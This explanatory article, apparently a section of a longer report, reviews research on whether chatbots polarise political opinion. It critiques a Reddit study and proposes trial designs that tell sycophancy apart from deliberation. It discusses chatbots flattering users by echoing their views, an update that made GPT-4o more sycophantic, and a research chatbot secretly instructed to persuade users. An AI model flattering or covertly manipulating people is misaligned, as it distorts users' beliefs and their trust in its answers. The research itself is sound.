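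After ChatGPT's release, liberal-leaning authors' comments moved 0.0030 in the liberal direction compared with the previous year, and conservative-leaning authors' comments moved 0.0026 in the conservative direction. Wang and colleagues say this is enough to move a typical comment into the most extreme 30 per cent on its side. Comments classed as AI-assisted also tended to echo the post they answered. This reinforced people's views when they replied to their own side and softened them when they replied to the other, but the reinforcing effect was stronger. Hostility and toxicity fell on both sides.

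The shift was less than a tenth of a standard deviation, which is smaller than the 30 per cent figure suggests. At least half of all comments score zero or very close to it because they contain hardly any of the listed phrases, so a tiny change in score is enough to pass many of them. The scores also agree poorly with other measures of slant. Wang and colleagues compared them with seven machine-learning classifiers, and the highest correlation was only about 0.03.

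A more serious problem is that the shift did not happen in the year ChatGPT came out. Wang and colleagues also ran their analysis with earlier dates in place of the actual release date, and their published results let readers calculate how each group's average changed around five dates. Negative numbers mean a shift in the liberal direction.

| Change around | Liberal-leaning authors | Conservative-leaning authors |
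|---|---|---|
| End of November 2020 | −0.0003 | −0.0001 |
| End of May 2021 | −0.0033 | +0.0018 |
| End of November 2021 | +0.0029 | −0.0029 |
| End of May 2022 | +0.0003 | −0.0002 |
| End of November 2022 (ChatGPT's release) | −0.0001 | −0.0003 |

Both groups moved outward at the start of June 2021 and back towards the centre at the start of December. Wang and colleagues used comments made between those dates to classify people as liberal or conservative. Someone who happened to write about gun violence that autumn counted as liberal-leaning, and by January they were probably writing about something else. Their comments would seem to drift towards the centre even if their opinions had not changed, an effect known as regression to the mean.

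By November 2022 the drift was over, and neither group's average changed much. But the method subtracts the previous year's change from the 2022 change. For liberal-leaning authors, −0.0001 minus 0.0029 gives −0.0030, which looks like polarisation. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured a departure from the previous year's seasonal pattern, not whether the groups moved apart in absolute terms. There was probably no such seasonal pattern, because almost nothing changed at the end of November 2020, as the first row of the table shows.

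Regression to the mean would also explain which commenters showed the largest effects. The effect was about four times as large among occasional commenters as among frequent ones. Wang and colleagues infer from this that occasional commenters relied more on ChatGPT, and the comments of this group did become longer and more predictable relative to the year before. But a classification based on few comments is more likely to result from chance. The effect was larger still among the third of commenters with the most extreme scores, yet their averages hardly moved in late 2022 either. The study therefore provides little evidence that ChatGPT polarised the forum.

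The finding that AI-assisted comments echo the posts they answer depends on the detector, though not on the comparison with 2021. The average comment had a "human probability" of only 29 per cent, although three quarters of the period came before ChatGPT existed, so the detector must have flagged many comments that people wrote by themselves. The comments it flagged were also longer. Some of the echo may come from length alone, because a longer reply to a post about voter ID laws is more likely to repeat the phrase "voter ID laws".

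The fall in hostility is more credible, because Wang and colleagues did not group authors by how hostile they were. Hostility also fell in the ChatGPT year but barely changed at the same point a year earlier. However, the fall is small, at roughly 3 per cent of a standard deviation, and the fall in toxicity is even smaller and only marginally significant.

ChatGPT may not have caused the fall in hostility. The American midterm elections took place three weeks before its release, and people may have calmed down after the campaign, whereas the comparison year had no such election. Hostility fell most among frequent commenters, whose writing showed little sign of AI assistance. Wang and colleagues suggest that polite AI-written comments made everyone else more polite, but the end of the campaign would also have affected everyone.

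People judge how divided their country is partly by the posts they see online, although posts are weak evidence of what their writers believe. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) examines how AI help changes readers' impressions, using experiments in which people wrote about political proposals with Claude, DeepSeek and ChatGPT. If such help makes writers sound more partisan than they are, perceived polarisation could rise even among people who have never used a chatbot, without anyone's actual position changing.

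## How a study could tell the two mechanisms apart

Whether months of chatbot use bring people's opinions closer together depends on how far the chatbot's replies shift towards each user's opinions and how far those opinions shift towards the replies. Researchers have mostly measured replies and opinions in separate studies. A simple model shows why one study needs to measure both.

### A model of repeated conversations

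Suppose a chatbot has a default position on an issue, which is what it tells somebody it knows nothing about, and a user's opinion lies at a distance x from it. The chatbot shifts its reply towards the user, to a distance λx from the default. If λ is 0, everyone hears the default answer, and if λ is 1, each user hears their own opinion. The user then moves a fraction w of the way towards the reply. After n conversations:

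distance from the default = x × (1 − w(1 − λ))^n

The table shows the result if w is 0.02 and each person has 50 political conversations, about one a week for a year. Democrats start at 3 on a scale from 0 to 10, Republicans start at 7, and the default is 5. These numbers are illustrative.

| λ | What users hear | Distance after 50 conversations | Party gap (4 at the start) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The same answer as everyone else | 36% of the original | 1.5 |
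| 0.5 | An answer halfway to their own view | 61% | 2.4 |
| 1 | Their own view | 100% | 4.0 |
| 1.2 | A more extreme version of their view | 122% | 4.9 |

In this model, moderate sycophancy only slows convergence. As in Burn-Murdoch's formula, the parties move apart only if the replies are more extreme than the users' own views, so the model leaves out people whose views harden when a chatbot merely agrees with them.

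The model also leaves out certainty, which could rise even if λ is 1 and positions stay the same. And it gives every chatbot the same default. If Democrats used a chatbot with a default of 4 and Republicans one with a default of 6, the gap would fall only to 2.7 even if neither chatbot adapted to its users.

Researchers cannot work out λ from a survey of opinions alone. The gap falls to 2.4 if λ is 0.5 and w is 0.02, but also if the chatbot gives everyone the same answer (λ = 0) and users move half as far towards it (w = 0.01). To distinguish a sycophantic chatbot from an unpersuasive one, researchers have to examine what the chatbot wrote.

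### Predictions that differ

Deliberation and sycophancy lead to different predictions about several other measurements.

| Measurement | If deliberation dominates | If sycophancy dominates |
|---|---|---|
| Spread and party gap | Usually fall | Rise |
| Attitude certainty | Could rise or fall | Rises |
| Memory on instead of off | Little difference | Wider gap and greater certainty |
| Chatbot knows the user's politics | Little difference, or more moderation | Wider gap |
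| Heavy users compared with light users | Heavy users move closer to the other side | Heavy users move further from it |
| Agreement on facts between users of opposite parties | Rises | Falls |

The party gap is the most important outcome but a poor way to identify the mechanism. It could stay the same because neither mechanism had an effect or because deliberation and sycophancy cancelled each other out. Certainty is ambiguous too, since people can become more confident after hearing both sides.

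Comparing chatbots with and without memory is a sharper test, because deliberation doesn't require a chatbot to remember the user. If memory widens the gap, sycophancy is the likelier explanation. The effect of knowing the user's politics is harder to interpret, because a chatbot can use that knowledge to support the user's views or to challenge them. Walter's chatbot, for example, used people's opinions to choose arguments against those opinions.

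If chatbot users from opposing parties come to agree on facts, they may have deliberated or simply believed the same source. Researchers could tell these apart by asking people to give the best argument for the other side, before and after the study. Deliberation should improve their answers, but believing the same source wouldn't necessarily do so.

Researchers should also ask people separately what they want and what they believe. In *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*, Egorov and Sonin (2026) mathematically model an AI adviser that is rewarded both for accuracy and for pleasing the person it advises. In their model, political distortion matters most when a person's preferences and beliefs conflict. For example, a tenant might support rent control but suspect that it reduces the supply of housing, and a chatbot could please her by saying that it does not. Egorov and Sonin show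 that researchers who vary stated preferences and beliefs independently can learn how closely an AI's advice follows the facts, even when they cannot change the facts.

### A proposed six-month trial

Ye Rim Oh's proposal, *Does AI Use Make People More Conservative or More Progressive?*, would test the two mechanisms on 600 to 900 adults in the United States or South Korea. It would divide them at random into three groups:

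- A control group would receive no chatbot and continue to follow the news as usual.
- A free-use group would receive a chatbot with ordinary settings.
- A balanced-use group would receive the same chatbot with instructions to present several perspectives, avoid endorsing any one of them, separate facts from values, and point out uncertainty.

At the start, after three months and after six months, participants would answer questions about eight to ten policy areas, their feelings towards each party and their confidence. Oh would count more extreme attitudes in the free-use group than in the balanced-use group as evidence for the sycophancy explanation, and lower polarisation in both chatbot groups than in the control group as evidence for the deliberation explanation.

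Comparing free and balanced use cannot isolate the effect of sycophancy, because the instructions for balanced use both discourage endorsement and add counterarguments. Even if an ordinary chatbot were not sycophantic about politics at all, the instructions would still show people arguments they would otherwise have missed, and their opinions might become less extreme. The free-use group would then look more extreme by comparison, and a researcher applying Oh's rule would wrongly attribute the difference to sycophancy.

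Two other design choices would limit what the trial could show. One of its main outcomes is the average change in an index of policy positions. If the parties moved apart by equal amounts, their changes would cancel out in that average. Researchers would also normally record only the topics of conversations, which protects privacy but would prevent them from finding out whether the chatbot had adapted its answers. Software on the participant's device could score each reply for political slant and send the researchers only the score.

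### Randomising memory

Switching memory on for some people and off for others isolates personalisation better than Oh's comparison does. Both groups use the same model with the same instructions, so they don't also differ in whether counterarguments were added. Researchers can do this in real accounts, as the Center for Information Technology Policy did in its audit of ChatGPT. But turning memory off does not remove all sycophancy, so a trial that found no difference would not rule sycophancy out.

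Google DeepMind researchers have tried a short version of this design on a different subject. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss personal relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot received summaries of earlier conversations, another's a profile based on a questionnaire, and the control group's chatbot had no information about the user. Feelings of closeness to the chatbot rose over the five days in all three groups, and personalisation had no detectable effect on them.

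On the first day of the trial, people in the memory group were 0.35 standard deviations less inclined to follow the chatbot's advice than the control group, although the chatbot had nothing to remember yet. Akbulut and colleagues suspect the cause was the personalisation instructions, which only the personalised chatbots received. A political trial should therefore give the chatbots in every group identical instructions.

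Memory may also change what people tell a chatbot. The number of personal details in people's messages rose by about 0.16 per session in the control group and 0.25 in the memory group. If people disclose more to a chatbot with memory, the chatbot will have more to adapt to each month, and a five-day study will miss much of the effect.

Researchers could also test whether a chatbot responds to a user's politics or becomes more agreeable when it has any profile. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes a suitable test, in which a model answers the same question with no profile, with the user's own profile, and with a very different person's profile. Participants would notice if they used a chatbot with a stranger's memories for months, so researchers could run this test separately on copies of their profiles.

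A registered experiment comes closest to measuring both the replies and the opinions. In *AI-Induced Confirmation Bias*, Thaler and Wang (2026) planned to recruit 1,000 people and have an AI interview each one about President Trump's policies on trade and the economy. Participants would then forecast whether public approval of each policy would rise over the next month. Some would forecast alone, some with an AI that had read their interview, and some with an AI that had not. The AI's forecast would show whether it adapts to the user, and the participant's forecast would show whether the user follows it. Thaler and Wang also planned to generate the forecast that the same person would have received from the other version of the AI.

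The experiment will test whether memory makes Democrats and Republicans disagree more about a factual question. It can't show what happens to policy positions over many conversations, and with only about 392 people per memory setting, it could easily miss a small effect.

### A design that varies memory and counterarguments

A longer trial could vary memory and counterarguments separately, using four groups. Memory would be on for half of the participants and off for the rest. In each condition, half of the participants would have a chatbot instructed to include the best case against any political opinion they express. Everything else would be the same.

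The table gives an invented example, in which memory widens the party gap by 0.10 points and counterarguments narrow it by 0.15.

| Change in party gap | No extra instruction | Counterarguments added |
|---|---|---|
| Memory off | 0 | −0.15 |
| Memory on | +0.10 | −0.05 |

Suppose Oh's free-use chatbot behaved like the one at the bottom left, and the instructions for balance turned it into the one at the top right. The trial would show a difference of 0.25, but researchers could not tell that only 0.10 came from personalisation. With four groups, they can compare both rows and both columns. They can also check whether counterarguments cancel the effect of memory, which matters to a company that wants to offer memory without creating personal echo chambers.

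Each month, researchers should also send the same political questions through every participant's account, asking each question several times. They could use the answers to estimate λ for each group and compare it with the changes in opinion.

### Lessons from X's feed

The experiment on X's algorithmic and chronological feeds is a good model for a field trial because it changed a real product without the company's help. X let users choose between the two feeds, so Gauthier and colleagues could ask participants to use one or the other. The survey company YouGov recruited active users in July 2023 and paid them $2.50 to stay on their assigned feed and answer a second survey at the end. A browser extension recorded the first 100 posts that some participants would see under each setting.

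The researchers could therefore connect changes in opinion to changes in content. The algorithm made conservative posts about 20 per cent more likely to appear and posts from news organisations 58 per cent less likely. People who switched to it gave conservative policy priorities 0.11 standard deviations more weight and became 0.12 standard deviations more favourable to the Kremlin's position on Ukraine. They were also 5.5 percentage points more likely to consider the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable. These changes seem to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents.

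In the X experiment, people who switched the algorithm off showed no comparable change in the other direction, and a chatbot trial could have the same problem. If most participants have used a chatbot with memory for a year, the chatbot may already have hardened their opinions, and switching memory off might change nothing. Researchers could then wrongly conclude that memory is harmless. A trial should therefore include many people who are new to chatbots or have never had memory on, and report their results separately. Only 24 per cent of participants in the X experiment began on the chronological feed, so its main finding depends on about 1,200 of the 4,965 people.

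Researchers can also change what a product shows its users. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) reordered the feeds of 1,256 consenting X users in real time for ten days, showing them either more or less content hostile to the other party or to democratic norms. A similar tool could add a counterargument to a chatbot's reply before the user reads it.

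### Eight weeks with a persuasive chatbot

The closest chatbot trial shows how rarely politics comes up when people choose what to discuss. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot service and had 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota use it for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, some people's chatbots had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The others used an unmodified chatbot.

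The secret arguments moved people 0.034 standard deviations towards the opposing view. Some people who had the unmodified chatbot then had a single conversation in which a chatbot argued openly against their view, and this moved them 0.36 standard deviations. After five weeks, only a third of the persuasion group had come across any mention of basic income. Velez and colleagues then added suggested topics and an economic news story to everyone's home screen, but 40 per cent of the group still had not come across it by the end.

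Since the chatbot argued against each person's view, this also tested the effect of adding counterarguments to ordinary use. Opponents of basic income moved by about 0.06 standard deviations and supporters by about 0.02, so the two sides may have drawn slightly closer. A chatbot that gave a full answer to every political question might have a larger effect, because the sentences that named basic income came to a median of only 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open argument.

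A preliminary test on the same service shows why researchers should survey people again after a trial ends. Participants had to discuss social media with chatbots that either argued it was good for mental health or gave a balanced account. The difference in attitudes was 0.17 standard deviations during the test, 0.10 three weeks later, and 0.03 after about nine weeks.

### How many people a trial needs

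The smallest effect that a trial can reliably detect depends mainly on the number of people and on how well their earlier answers predict their later ones:

smallest detectable effect = 2.8 × √(2/n) × √(1 − r²)

The effect is measured in standard deviations, n is the number of people in each group, and r is the correlation between baseline and later answers. The figure 2.8 gives the trial 80 per cent power, or an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect of that size at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

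| People per group | Without baseline answers | With baseline answers (r = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| 300 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| 1,000 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| 2,300 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| 6,300 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

Oh's trial would have 200 to 300 people per group. That is enough to detect effects as large as those of chatbots built to moderate opinions, which were about 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations. Ordinary use probably has much smaller effects. To detect an effect of 0.05 standard deviations, a trial would need about 6,300 people per group, or about 2,300 if it adjusted for participants' baseline answers and these had a correlation of 0.8 with their final answers.

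Asking the baseline questions several times can further reduce the number of participants needed. Velez and colleagues used up to six earlier measurements of each person's view of basic income. With 2,566 people in the final comparison, their estimate had a standard error of 0.018, which gives a detectable effect of about 0.05 (2.8 times the standard error). This precision corresponds to a correlation of about 0.89 between the earlier and final measurements, at which a trial needs only about 1,300 people per group to detect an effect of that size. Extra surveys before a trial may therefore be cheaper than extra participants.

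A design with four groups doesn't need twice as many people as a design with two, because everyone with memory on can be compared with everyone with memory off, and the same people can then be regrouped to test counterarguments. With a correlation of 0.8, about 4,600 people in total would be enough to detect an effect of 0.05 from either change. Testing whether memory and counterarguments alter each other's effects would take four times as many people if that interaction were also 0.05.

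The same figures apply to the party gap if both parties move equally far in opposite directions. The uncertainty about the gap is twice that about a single average, but the gap also changes by twice as much as each party does. Detecting a change in the spread requires larger samples. With 300 people per group and no baseline answers, a trial would reliably detect only changes of about 16 per cent or more in the standard deviation, whereas the rise in DeliberationBench would be about 3 per cent if the standard deviation started at 3.

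### Compliance and other chatbots

Some participants will hardly use their assigned chatbot. Researchers should still compare everyone as assigned (an intention-to-treat analysis). Oh would add a separate analysis of only the people who followed the instructions, but this loses much of the benefit of random assignment, because people who persist with a chatbot that keeps disagreeing with them probably differ from people who persist with an agreeable one.

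A better way to estimate the effect on people who received the treatment is:

effect on recipients = difference between assigned groups / difference in the share who received it

In the trial by Velez and colleagues, assignment to the persuasion group raised the share of people who encountered the intended arguments by 51 percentage points. Dividing the effect of assignment, 0.034 standard deviations, by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 standard deviations for encountering the arguments. This assumes that the instructions had no effect on people who never encountered them.

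Low use also raises the number of participants needed. If only 60 per cent of people receive the treatment, an effect of 0.05 on recipients becomes a difference of 0.03 between the groups. The trial then needs 1/0.6², or about 2.8, times as many people, which raises the number per group from 2,300 to about 6,400. Gauthier and colleagues had less trouble with this because about 85 per cent of their participants said they had mostly or always kept to their assigned feed. But those participants only had to leave a setting alone, whereas participants in a chatbot trial have to start conversations.

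The control group causes the opposite problem, because its members may use chatbots anyway. About half of American adults already do, and few would stop for six months. If 90 per cent of the treatment group and 50 per cent of the control group discussed politics with a chatbot, a real effect of 0.05 would appear as a difference of only 0.02. This is less of a problem when comparing memory on with memory off, since both groups have a chatbot. But a participant whose chatbot has no memory could take political questions to another that does. Akbulut and colleagues therefore recorded people's use of other AI systems and found that accounting for it did not change their results.

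Velez and colleagues made their service more attractive by letting people bring a summary of their preferences from the chatbot they already used. A memory trial would have to omit this feature or offer it only to the group with memory. Otherwise, the chatbot without memory would receive much of the information the trial was meant to withhold from it.

### Updates and self-chosen topics

A company can change its chatbot in the middle of a trial. A six-month study of ChatGPT that included April 2025, when OpenAI made GPT-4o more sycophantic, would have covered two rather different products. If all groups receive an update at the same time, comparing them is still fair, but the result is an average that may describe neither version. Researchers can avoid this by running a fixed version of a model on their own service, though they then study a less familiar product that may be out of date by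 the time they publish. If they use a commercial chatbot, they can at least use the monthly test questions to see when its behaviour changed.

Participants also choose their own topics, and the version of the chatbot may influence that choice. If an agreeable chatbot encourages more people to talk about politics, the people who discuss politics might differ between the groups, so comparing only them would be misleading. Velez and colleagues addressed this by replaying each person's conversations from before the trial through the modified chatbot to predict how often it would find an opening to persuade. The third of people with the most predicted openings had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the third with the fewest, but their opinions did not change more. A trial could similarly compare heavy and light users, classified by their behaviour before the groups received different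 chatbots.

Another solution is to randomise the topics as well. The study could occasionally suggest that each participant discuss one of four policies, chosen at random from ten. Researchers could then compare how much that person's views changed on those four policies and on the other six. This would produce more political conversations and more information from each participant, but the conversations would be less spontaneous.

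### Other trials

Some shorter studies separate agreement from other features of a chatbot's answers. Caprini, Goldberg and Jimenez Duran (2026), in *The supply and demand of AI sycophancy*, registered an experiment in which 800 Americans answer questions and rate an AI's response to each one. Half of the participants get questions about political and social misperceptions. When a participant is wrong, the AI agrees 45 per cent of the time in one version and 25 per cent in the other, but it gives the correct answer almost equally often (44 and 47 per cent). Researchers can therefore use the ratings to measure how much people value agreement, apart from accuracy. *AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) varies sycophancy and biased information in an experiment on ranked-choice voting, a system in which voters list candidates in order of preference. Many people know little about this system,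 so they should have few settled opinions on it.

The largest registered trial of unrestricted chatbot use took place around Benin's presidential election of 12 April 2026. *AI Chatbots as a Source of Political Information* (Eke and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to recruit 3,000 university students, with 1,000 in each of three groups. One group would get free access to a general-purpose chatbot through WhatsApp, another would get the same chatbot and a fact-checking one, and a control group would get neither. Students could use the chatbots as much as they liked for about six weeks, and quizzes with rewards would encourage use. The researchers would collect usage logs and measure political knowledge, policy positions and voting.

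The control group may be less likely to use other chatbots than an American control group would be, because mobile data is expensive in Benin, though students probably have better access than most people. With 1,000 people per group, the trial could detect effects of about 0.08 to 0.13 standard deviations. It could show whether access to a chatbot brings students' policy positions closer together or pushes them apart, if the researchers analyse the spread of opinion as well as the averages. But all the students with access receive the same general-purpose chatbot, so the trial cannot show how much of any change came from the chatbot adapting to them.
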